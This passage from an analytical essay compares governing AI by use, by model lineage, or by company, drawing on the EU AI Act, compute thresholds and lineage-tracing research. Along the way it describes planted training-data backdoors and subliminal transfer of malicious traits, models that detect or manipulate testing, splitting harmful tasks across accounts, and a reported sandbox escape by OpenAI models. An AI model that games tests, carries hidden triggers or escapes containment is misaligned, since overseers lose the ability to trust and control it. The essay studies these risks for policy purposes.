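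A newer ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system intended for this purpose. It also may not sell one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images unless it has taken reasonable safety measures, which could include training the model to refuse or filtering its outputs. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system for the prohibited purpose.

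Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in an image consented. European legislators accordingly took the user's purpose into account, but also required safeguards from the provider. This combination is close to what O'Keefe recommended.

### Texas and the job advertisement

House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025, would have placed duties on developers, distributors and users of AI. It would have required a risk management plan and an algorithmic impact assessment for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services, such as banking and healthcare, or to opportunities, such as jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that at least a dozen US states have had proposals with the same basic framework.

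Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such paperwork might be reasonable for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. They object that the bill's definition of a decision also covered small choices leading up to the final one. In their example, a small business that advertises a job on social media might have to write a plan and an assessment because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. The same might be true if a manager used a language model to help draft the job description.

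The example fits a larger employer better, because by Ball and Ramakrishnan's own account the bill exempted users that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. The problem also comes from one broad definition, which legislators could narrow. Under the EU Act, for instance, a provider can avoid the high-risk duties by documenting that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk.

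A narrower definition would not remove the duplication. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, but far more companies use their models. If 50,000 employers each spent ten hours assessing the same hiring tool, they would spend 500,000 hours in total, much of it on identical questions about a model none of them built. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect companies to leave decisions about AI to senior managers, which would discourage employees from experimenting with new uses.

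The European Union itself acknowledges in its 2026 regulation that compliance has taken more effort than expected. The regulation also relaxes the duty of every provider and deployer to ensure that staff know enough about AI, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Providers and deployers must now support their employees' learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

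### What operators cannot detect

A more basic objection is that some dangers form during training and operators cannot detect them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks in which someone plants malicious messages in a model's training data so that a particular later event makes the model malfunction. The retailer could test its agent on 5,000 past conversations and find nothing, because none contained the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that use-based rules make little sense against a system that might blackmail or defraud its own user.

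Frazier and Reddie, who favor context-based governance, concede that later adjustments often cannot fully correct what a model learned from its original data, and they want developers to disclose more about that data. Under their proposal, the operator's assessment is therefore useful only if the developer cooperates.

Disclosure helps only with risks that someone has recognized. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that a supplier may withhold what it knows for commercial reasons or be unaware that it has created a risk. The risk may also be emergent. The EU Act requires developers of general-purpose models to pass on documentation, but that documentation is generic. A developer can describe known biases in its data without being able to predict how they will affect a bank in Frankfurt and another in London.

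Operators may also have reasons not to monitor closely. The same paper warns that rigorous monitoring produces evidence that regulators can use against the company doing it. Under Article 26, an operator must suspend a system once it has reason to suspect a risk, so an operator that investigates less will find fewer reasons to suspend. The separate duty to monitor limits this incentive, but a regulator would have to check how well the operator fulfills it.

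### Lists, processes and outcomes

Legislators cannot list every use of a general-purpose system in advance, since some uses do not exist yet. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes, for example, that systems producing deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) do not fit neatly into the Act's high-risk categories. The new ban fills part of this gap, but it took effect 28 months after the Act entered into force and leaves out non-sexual deepfakes. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom could investigate whether the platform X had managed the risk of users encountering illegal AI images there, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating such images, because its powers concerned what people share on platforms.

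The paper makes a related criticism of the Act's process rules, which specify what companies must do rather than what they must achieve. It calls these rules over-inclusive, because a requirement that suits credit scoring may be wrong for content moderation, and under-inclusive, because they miss risks that nobody anticipated in 2024. The argument is legal rather than empirical, and its examples don't involve agents. But the paper's description of agents suggests that agents would make both problems worse. A user sets an agent's goal, but the agent chooses the means, can recruit other AI systems and may change its behavior over time.

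A regulator can easily confirm that the retailer has assigned an employee to oversee its refund agent. But if the agent handles 2,000 claims in an eight-hour day, that employee has less than 15 seconds to review each one. The paper concludes that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is not enough and that companies must also put technical limits on what it can do. The retailer could, for example, cap total daily refunds, which it can do without understanding the model.

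*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* proposes regulating applications and their consequences. A general-purpose model may produce unsuitable content when used to write children's stories, breach confidentiality when used to draft legal documents, or introduce security flaws when used to write code. A single rule for all three uses would have to rely on something they share, such as the model's size, which is a poor predictor of any of these harms. Specialist regulators and existing laws already deal with many of these harms.

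A rule about consequences does not need to list every use. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the model was poorly understood. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defense and held the tax authority responsible for deploying the system and using its output. By then, the system had led to debt collection that did people serious long-term damage.

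### Harm that comes too early

Timing matters most when harm is irreversible. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* compares catastrophic risks from AI with nuclear power, where governments restrict access to dangerous materials instead of waiting for contamination. It accepts rules based on technical properties under three conditions: rules about uses would be impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. One of its examples is the risk that AI will help people develop biological weapons.

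This exception covers many of the dangers that most concern Ball and Ramakrishnan, who accept some use-based rules and limit their proposal to the most advanced AI. The two sides therefore disagree less about catastrophic risks than about what the default should be for everything else.

Some use-based rules apply before deployment. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers to assess high-risk systems first. But that duty depends on an intended use, so it would not help if thieves stole a general-purpose model before anyone had chosen a use for it. Internal deployment raises similar problems, which lead some analysts to prefer firm-level rules.

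### Which hazards a deployment review finds

Reviewing a deployment works well for hazards the operator can observe and change. A hospital can discover that its patients differ from those in the training data, and an employer can discover that its reviewers lack the time or authority to overrule a hiring tool. The retailer could even find the conflict between its refund agent and its fraud agent, since it runs both and can ask for their specifications.

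Rare flaws in a shared model are much harder to find this way. Suppose a flaw appears once in 50,000 conversations and the retailer's agent handles 5,000 a month. The retailer should expect one case every ten months and would probably dismiss it as a fluke. Across 10,000 similar retailers, the same flaw would cause about 1,000 cases a month. The developer could recognize the pattern if the retailers reported their cases, but Article 26 requires such reports only for high-risk systems. In Europe, national authorities supervise most deployers, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so evidence of the flaw could be scattered among many offices.

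Even a perfect review of every deployment would miss some hazards. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that financial firms whose agents rely on similar models and data may adopt the same strategy without agreeing to. Each bank could correctly conclude that its own agent would sell a reasonable amount of stock when prices fell, yet the agents could cause a crash if they all sold at once.

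## Governing models and their lineages

No bank could find that problem by examining its own agent. A developer whose model drives many of the agents has a better chance, because it can test the model once for everyone who uses it. It is also usually the only company that can retrain the model. Rules for individual models rely on these advantages. Nobody can examine every model closely, so the rules need a way to select which models to cover, and lawmakers have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training.

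### Compute thresholds

For some large language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 operations.

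The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also assess the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

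A developer whose model meets the threshold can argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. But a developer cannot use its safeguards to argue that a model falls outside the category, because the Commission regards those as a way of managing the risk. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

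American policymakers set the threshold ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used 10^26.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* traces how the California definition changed. In May 2024 the bill also covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. After critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that alternative with an added requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. The earlier version would have extended to capable models trained with less compute as training methods improved, while the later one would have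 exempted models trained with a great deal of compute as computing became cheaper.

The same paper explains that compute is appealing because capabilities tend to rise with it and regulators can measure and verify it more easily than capabilities. But compute is only a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. Either proxy can be inaccurate, and a company that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to increase capabilities without increasing compute.

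### How the proxy weakened

Better training methods now let developers build small models that perform as well as older, larger ones, which makes training compute a weaker proxy for capability. The shift of computation from training to use weakens it further. Suppose two companies run the same model, and one lets it write 500 tokens of reasoning before it answers while the other allows 50,000. The second company's system uses roughly 100 times as much computation on each answer and may solve problems that the first cannot, even though both systems have the same training compute.

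Synthetic data, which is generated by models and used to train other models, creates a third gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the computation it uses to generate private synthetic data. It does not have to count the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to train a parent model used in distillation. For example, a parent model might be trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, then use another 10^22 to generate worked solutions to mathematics problems. If a smaller model is trained on those solutions with 10^24 operations, its total is 1.01 × 10^24, about a tenth of the threshold, even though its parent's training used five times the threshold.

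LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* warned in February 2025 that efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the EU's threshold. By 2026 the threshold also risked covering too many models. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and governments had urged an update. The Commission had not committed to one, although a review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

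Changing the threshold can't solve both problems. Raising it would exempt models that are no longer exceptional, but also more of the small, capable ones. Lowering it would do the opposite. The Commission's power to designate models helps with the small ones, but only if it learns about them, and developers have no duty to notify it of models below the threshold.

### When a changed model is a new one

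Anyone who sets a compute threshold must also decide which training counts toward which model, because developers usually go on to fine-tune a finished model, compress it, merge it with other versions or train it again on newer data.

The Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model, before or after release, as part of one model's lifecycle. That lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first long stage of training that builds general abilities. An earlier draft would have let a provider's own changes produce a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Under the final rule, a developer must keep assessing the model and adding up its compute as it changes, so a model that starts at 9 × 10^24 operations can cross the threshold a year after release.

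If another company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission takes it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The new provider must then document its own changes and data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of its version. The Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances.

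Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and three firms modify it in turn, each adding 20% of the original compute.

| Company | Operations added | Share of original | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 8.0 × 10^24 | | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Firm A | 1.6 × 10^24 | 20% | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Firm B | 1.6 × 10^24 | 20% | 11.2 × 10^24 |
| Firm C | 1.6 × 10^24 | 20% | 12.8 × 10^24 |

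A third of the original compute is about 2.7 × 10^24, so no firm reaches the threshold. Together they add 60% of the original compute, which would put a single firm well over it. The guidelines compare "the modification" with "the original model", and their passage on modifiers has no rule for adding up the work of successive firms. Measuring each firm's work against the model it started from would not help, because Firm C's share would then fall to 14%.

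Yet Firm B's compute takes the running total past 10^25. The guidelines' annex requires developers to count the compute behind any existing parameters they reuse, so by that measure the model now belongs in the systemic-risk category. It is unclear who should report it, because Firm B is not a provider under the one-third test and the original developer's lifecycle covers only work done by or for that developer.

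The Commission could still close this gap in a particular case. The one-third test is only an indication and the guidelines are not binding, so officials could find that Firm B had changed the model significantly. They could also designate the model themselves. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, has published answers to common questions, including some about models modified by another actor, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

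The result can depend on what a firm knows about the original model. If Firm A can neither learn nor estimate the compute used to train a model without systemic risk, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Firm A's modification is almost 50 times that limit, so Firm A would become a provider. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore give its customers duties they would not otherwise have.

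SB 1047 would have used a fixed threshold, covering a model fine-tuned from a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, that compute threshold is 3% of the original compute, whereas the EU's test would require more than 33%. Neither threshold depends on what the extra training changes. A brief round of fine-tuning that makes a model comply with requests it used to refuse could matter more than a long one that improves its Portuguese.

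### What descendants inherit

The main reason to assess a lineage as well as its members is that flaws can cross these legal boundaries. One way this happens is through fine-tuning, which starts from the parent's parameters, so a child keeps much of what the parent learned, including its weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that inputs designed to make a base model misbehave work better on its fine-tuned descendants than inputs designed against unrelated models. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden triggers experimenters planted in Qwen and Llama models still worked after fine-tuning.

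Flaws can also pass through training data. Hong and colleagues found an example in Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4. The company had inadvertently trained an initial version on false statements that Claude 3 had produced, and the new model repeated them. If Claude 4 began with its own pre-training run, as a new generation usually does, the flaw passed between two models that the Commission would treat as separate.

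In that case, someone could have found the false statements by reading the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that reading the data is not always enough. They instructed a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the word "owl" never appeared in the new training data.

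The researchers repeated the experiment with a more worrying trait. This time the teacher was a model that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while comparison models did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. To help explain this, Cloud, Le and colleagues proved that if both models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Lists of numbers are artificial training data, and a liking for owls would be harmless in an office assistant. But developers often train new versions of a model on outputs from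 earlier ones, and that is when filtering the data offers the least protection.

Shared ancestry can also defeat safeguards that look independent. Suppose the retailer's refund agent and fraud agent each miss one fraudulent claim in 100. If their errors are independent, one fraudulent claim in 10,000 will get past both. But if both vendors fine-tuned the same open model, the wording that fools one agent may fool the other. In the worst case, the two would always fail together, and one fraudulent claim in 100 would succeed. Engineers made the same mistake of assuming independent failures with the aircraft battery, and the retailer could avoid it by asking both vendors which model they started from.

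Models built from the same base model are more likely to share a flaw, but not certain to. Fine-tuning can weaken an inherited flaw or introduce a new one. When someone finds a serious flaw in a base model, investigators can use its lineage to identify models that may have the same flaw, but they still have to test them.

### Recording and inferring descent

Making that list is often difficult. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. All but two had a model card, but the cards rarely disclosed in any standard form how other models had shaped the listed model, for example through synthetic data or distillation. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage" problem, because a company that builds on such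 a model cannot tell where the model's behavior came from.

Hong and colleagues propose a fuller record called the model map, a graph in which points represent models, datasets, websites and tests, and arrows show which influenced which. They distinguish 13 kinds of influence, including fine-tuning, distillation and the use of one model to filter another's data. They mapped 15 families of models by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some nine steps removed from the final model.

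The map of one family, OLMo 3, contains 1,357 dependencies. Its size partly reflects how much its developer discloses, so a small map may mean that the model is simple or that its developer discloses little. A developer can attach its map to the one its supplier has already made, so each company needs to document only its own step. If one company refuses, the maps of all the developers after it will have a gap.

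Where records are missing, researchers try to infer descent from behavior. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, gave 305 models the same 600 prompts. They converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, joined these into one long list per model, and compressed the list by a random projection. The result is a short vector, which they call the model's DNA. By their definition, the distance between two models' vectors must stay within fixed multiples of the difference in their behavior:

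c₁ × d(f, g) ≤ ‖DNA(f) − DNA(g)‖ ≤ c₂ × d(f, g)

Here f and g are two models, d measures how differently they behave, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Models that behave alike therefore get similar vectors. Wu and colleagues found undocumented relationships between models, and their method matched or outperformed earlier ones on several tasks. But a distance is the same in both directions, so it can be evidence that two models are related, but it doesn't show which came first or whether both descend from a third.

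Ogawa and colleagues infer the direction of descent from the probabilities that models assign to given text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later descendants tend to keep that increase. Suppose a base model is fine-tuned on legal questions to make a child, which is then fine-tuned on medical questions to make a grandchild. The grandchild improves on the base model in both subjects, but on the child only in medicine. An algorithm can then choose the family tree that best fits all such comparisons.

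Across 25 experimental trees, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time when the researchers tested it with the original training examples, compared with about 17% for guessing in trees of seven models. This is a good result, but the conditions were favorable because the method assumes that the investigator has every model in the family and knows every subject used for fine-tuning. It also excludes merged models, which have more than one parent.

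An uncooperative company can make a model's lineage harder to trace. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider someone who steals a model and disguises it by deleting some of its parameters or fine-tuning it over several generations. They also consider a company that falsely claims to have made the parent of a successful model.

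Shang and colleagues' test compares the parameters of the parent and child models. It subtracts the child's parameters from the parent's and uses the difference to build a third network, which represents what fine-tuning changed. If the child descends from the parent, the knowledge in the child and the third network should add up to the parent's. Shang and colleagues report reliable results for language models, image generators and classifiers. But an investigator needs both models' parameters, and they expect that getting them may take a court order. Under their theorem, a match is necessary for descent, so a mismatch is stronger evidence against descent than a match is for it.

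### DeepSeek's students and their descendants

Distillation between companies is harder to place in a model lineage. Developers sometimes disclose it. The makers of OLMo 2, for example, reported fine-tuning it partly on responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Other cases are disputed. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers now forbid customers from training competing models on the providers' outputs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported attempts to collect outputs for that purpose.

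Jang and colleagues studied a group of models whose history is public. The Chinese company DeepSeek used responses from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to train two small versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a model by another Chinese company, Alibaba. Various groups then trained the resulting models further, and the researchers examined twelve of these descendants. All twelve got their starting parameters from Alibaba's line and part of their training from DeepSeek's, so a tree that allows each model only one parent would have to leave out one of the two companies.

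Jang and colleagues used grammar to test whether the teacher was still recognizable. They replaced each word in a response with its part of speech, counted sequences of three to five parts of speech, and built a profile of the patterns each candidate teacher tends to use. They removed the patterns that all candidates share, then checked whether a descendant was closer to one candidate than the usual similarity among the candidates would predict.

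The method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve descendants on each of four sets of prompts. It also correctly found that the two original Qwen models had not learned from R1. A rival method, which needs a copy of the student from before distillation, identified all twelve on mathematics prompts, but none on one set of conversation prompts and only four on the other. When the researchers instead gave it a copy from after distillation, a mistake an outside auditor might make, it identified only three on the mathematics prompts.

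These are strong results for one teacher and two distilled parents. Ten of the twelve descendants had received no further R1 responses, so the patterns had survived later training. However, the method can only choose among the candidates it is given. Jang and colleagues also warn that successive versions of the same model may be too similar to separate. If the method identifies no teacher, one of the candidates may still have been the teacher.

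The two ancestors probably passed on different things. DeepSeek built R1 on its own base model, not on Qwen, so if the subliminal-learning results hold here, R1 should not have passed hidden traits to the students, although it could have passed on errors written out in its responses. A weakness in the parameters more likely came from Alibaba's Qwen. An investigator therefore needs to know both ancestors and how each contributed. The grammar test would lead the investigator to DeepSeek even when the flaw came from Qwen.

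Under European rules, the compute behind Qwen's parameters counts toward a descendant's total, but the compute used to train R1 does not. The one-third test also captures almost no distillation. Suppose a base model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.6 × 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens of another model's responses would take about 4.2 × 10^20, less than a thousandth as much. The student might reason far better as a result, but under the one-third test the company that fine-tuned it would have no duties as a provider. The Commission would have to rely on its broader test of whether the model's capabilities had changed significantly.

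No company controls the whole lineage. According to Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled models fall under both a permissive open-source license and the license terms of their base models. They add that developers who publish a model's parameters often have no practical way to monitor or correct what others do with them. If Alibaba found a flaw in Qwen2.5-Math, it could publish a repaired version but could not retrain the twelve descendants.

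A lineage can serve as a unit of analysis, but it cannot hold legal duties. A law would have to give each company a duty for its own step in the lineage, such as naming the models it used and passing on warnings about them. Who should pay when an inherited flaw hurts someone is a separate question.

The EU already requires providers to document their models, but it exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from most of that duty. The exemption spares small developers a burden, but open models are the easiest for others to fine-tune, merge and release again. Although anyone can inspect an open model's parameters, they do not include a record of the earlier models it was derived from.

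## The case for governing organizations, and the objections to it

The companies that build and modify a family of models have to keep records and answer for flaws, because the models cannot. Some specialists want to go further and make the whole company the unit that auditors and regulators assess. Brundage argued for this in his 2025 essay, where he wanted people to spend less time asking whether a system such as OpenAI's o3 is safe and more time asking whether OpenAI's work as a whole could cause a catastrophe.

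His argument has six premises:

- Security against theft and tampering is mostly a property of an organization.
- Harmful use often becomes visible only in a context wider than one system.
- Organizations change more slowly than systems, so outsiders with little time can assess them more thoroughly.
- Checks that begin with a product launch miss internal deployment.
- A dishonest company can show inspectors a different system from the one it uses.
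- The word "system" has become too vague to build rules on.

Any of these could be false while the others are true, and they do not all support the same kind of rule.

### Security, context and internal use

Developers have often argued that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm. Brundage expects this argument to fail as models improve, leaving safety dependent on filters and other safeguards. A thief who copies a model's parameters can run the model without those safeguards. The theft's success may depend on how quickly the company patches its software or whether employees can open work accounts on their own phones, and testing the model would not reveal either.

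Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that research-related intellectual property has been stolen from at least two frontier AI companies. This supports the premise, though only for models whose parameters the company does not plan to release publicly. It is also a reason to examine companies, but not to select them by size. Under EU rules, for example, whether a company must protect a model from theft depends mainly on the compute used to train it.

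Outsiders who accept the case for governing organizations may still lack the information to act on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies, does not assess what companies invest in protecting model parameters, because companies rarely disclose it.

Brundage's example about context is a language model that receives many requests about weaknesses in one open-source code library. The requests may come from the library's maintainers, who want to repair it, or from a government agency that wants to attack computers running it. To tell which, a company needs staff who research the accounts' email addresses and sometimes consult the authorities. He calls the existence and quality of such a team an organizational question, though he allows that one might call it a question about the platform.

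A company also sees only part of what an attacker does. Brundage and colleagues mention attackers who divide a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and send them from several accounts. A company can connect accounts on its own service, but if the attacker sends half of the pieces to a competitor's model, neither company will have the whole plan in its logs. The premise therefore shows that a single system is too narrow a unit to govern, without establishing that a single company is wide enough.

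Internal deployment is a more direct problem for launch-based checks. A developer might keep its most capable model for its own researchers and sell only smaller models distilled from it. If outsiders start testing when a launch approaches, they may never test the larger model. The Future of Life Institute found that even for OpenAI models that did reach the public, external testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how external testing related to internal use. Reporting rules can also fail to cover internal use. California's duty to report serious incidents did not cover the harm that an internal OpenAI safety test did to another company in 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

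Legislators could fix part of this by requiring a test before a model's first internal use, while still regulating one model at a time. But a regulator cannot test a model it does not know about. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check how a company allocates its computing hardware, partly because a large unannounced training run could contribute heavily to the company's risk. Auditors need access to the company's own records to do this, so the case for governing organizations is strong on this point.

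### The Volkswagen problem

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Brundage uses "the Volkswagen problem" for any case in which inspectors may not be examining the real system. He expects it where the stakes are high and the parties distrust each other, such as between two rival militaries that would both prefer to be cautious about using AI in combat. Inspectors would then need evidence about the circumstances around the system, such as whether trucks left a nuclear site just before an inspection, or whether managers pressed engineers to meet an unrealistic schedule. Brundage concludes that, by definition, the problem can be addressed only at the level of the organization.

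That conclusion is too strong for products outsiders can obtain. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Brundage and colleagues themselves mention a tool, stampr-AI, that checks whether the model behind a public interface has changed. Outsiders can't run such a check on a model that only a company's staff use, so the conclusion holds for those models.

A model may also behave differently when tested without anyone having planned it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, acknowledges that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Honest engineers could not reveal this in interviews because they would not know about it, so someone would have to study the model.

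Brundage was still using the Volkswagen example in a conversation in April 2026 (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). By then he ran the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, so he had an institutional interest in the argument.

### Correct findings about the wrong thing

An honest company can mislead auditors too. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways to make what they call an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion reached by treating one part of an organization as enough to assess the whole.

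| Error | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | Auditors approve the flagship chatbot but never examine an internal tool with broader permissions |
| Configuration drift | Auditors test a system, and the company then adds a tool or relaxes a filter |
| Non-compositional safety | A model refuses harmful requests in a chat but helps with them as part of an agent that takes many steps |
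| Boundary mismatch | Auditors test a well-protected public interface, while the stored parameters behind it have weak protection |

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors can be most confident in their findings when they audit at the company level, even if such audits are hard. Portfolio blindness and boundary mismatch support this conclusion, because an auditor must see the whole company to know what is missing. Configuration drift and non-compositional safety support it less, since an auditor could catch many such problems by monitoring the finished system in use.

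The same errors can also occur at the level of organizations. An auditor might approve a developer but overlook a customer's data center that holds a custom version of its model. The paper also does not independently confirm the 2025 arguments, because its 48 authors include Ball and Ramakrishnan as well as Brundage, though it notes that not every author endorses every claim.

### What counts as one company

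Brundage illustrates the vagueness of "system" with o3. OpenAI first reported several test results for o3, depending on how much computing power it could use, and then built it into an agent called Deep Research. If OpenAI offered a version of Deep Research with far more computing power, any decision about whether it was the same system would be arbitrary. A company, by contrast, has an organization chart, a headquarters and a mailing address. Ball had made a similar point in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that if models begin to learn continually after release, "the model" will no longer be a fixed object, but the corporate entity will remain familiar.

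Companies also have unclear boundaries. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google. But courts have long experience deciding which subsidiaries belong together and almost none deciding whether two versions of an agent are the same. A company's boundaries are therefore still easier to settle than an agent's.

### Do organizations change slowly?

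Brundage cited the safety policies that leading developers publish as evidence of slow change. He believed that Anthropic, which had revised its policy most often, had done so at most four times. Over the same period, each company had launched more than four systems and had often changed them many times.

Anthropic's changelog now lists nine versions. The first four appeared from September 2023 to May 2025, about 200 days apart on average. The next five appeared between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about 34 days apart on average. Some revisions may be minor, so the count alone does not show that the company's practices are unstable.

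Before the major February revision of its policy, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It reasons that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

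Other companies have moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. According to its reviewers, OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The institute relies mainly on public information and cannot verify that companies do what they say, which limits many of its grades. This matters less here because the changes are in published documents that anyone can compare.

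This is serious evidence against the premise as Brundage stated it. He wanted outsiders to focus on whether a company follows its stated policies, because the answer would apply to all its systems. But a company can pass that check by weakening its policies first. An auditor who visited Anthropic in January 2026 and again in March would have held it to two different promises about pausing, even if nothing else at the company had changed.

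The retreat is not a reason to go back to examining single models. A revised policy affects every model the company builds, and an evaluator testing one of them would have no reason to notice the revision. The better response is to judge companies by more than their own policies. Brundage and colleagues would also use laws and industry best practices. They still think governance and safety culture change more slowly than products, but they would add reviews after major events to the periodic ones.

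The list of companies that can afford to build the most advanced AI probably changes slowly. That matters more for deciding whom a law should cover than for deciding what it should require, and Ball and Ramakrishnan treat those as separate choices.

### Trigger and substance

In Ball and Ramakrishnan's terms, a law has an entity-based trigger if it applies to a company because of something about the company, such as its spending. It has entity-based substance if it regulates the company's activities as a whole, including some unrelated to any particular model. A law can have either without the other.

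| | Requirement about models | Requirement about the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-based trigger** | A developer that trains a model above a compute threshold must test that model | A developer that trains one such model must screen all its staff for insider threats |
| **Entity-based trigger** | A developer that spends enough on AI research must publish a description of how each public model should behave | The same developer must appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board |

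Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer an entity-based trigger and think the substance should often be entity-based too. Their illustrative law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They do not defend that figure, and note that legislators could instead count only spending on compute. They also think a law with a model-based trigger and entity-based substance would be a sensible intermediate step.

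One advantage of their spending trigger is that developers can't gain an exemption by testing less. If a law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, a developer could avoid it by not looking for such abilities. The draft covers a developer that has spent $2 billion, whatever its researchers discover.

The trigger also removes the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The European Commission needs its one-third test because a company's duties depend on that decision. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, covered developers would regularly disclose whether they have found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model they are training, storing or deploying. Between reports, a developer might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. Someone would still have to judge what counts as "major", but it wouldn't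 matter how the developer drew the lines between its models.

Their draft still relies partly on technical definitions. It covers research on models that learn from "extensive, diverse datasets" and are intended for a wide range of intellectual tasks. Suppose a drug company spends $1.2 billion on AI, of which $300 million goes to models that also write reports and answer general questions. Whether the law covers the company depends on how its accountants classify the other $900 million. Bommasani and colleagues warn that companies may widely exempt themselves when they alone determine whether a rule covers them, citing an earlier New York AI law as an example.

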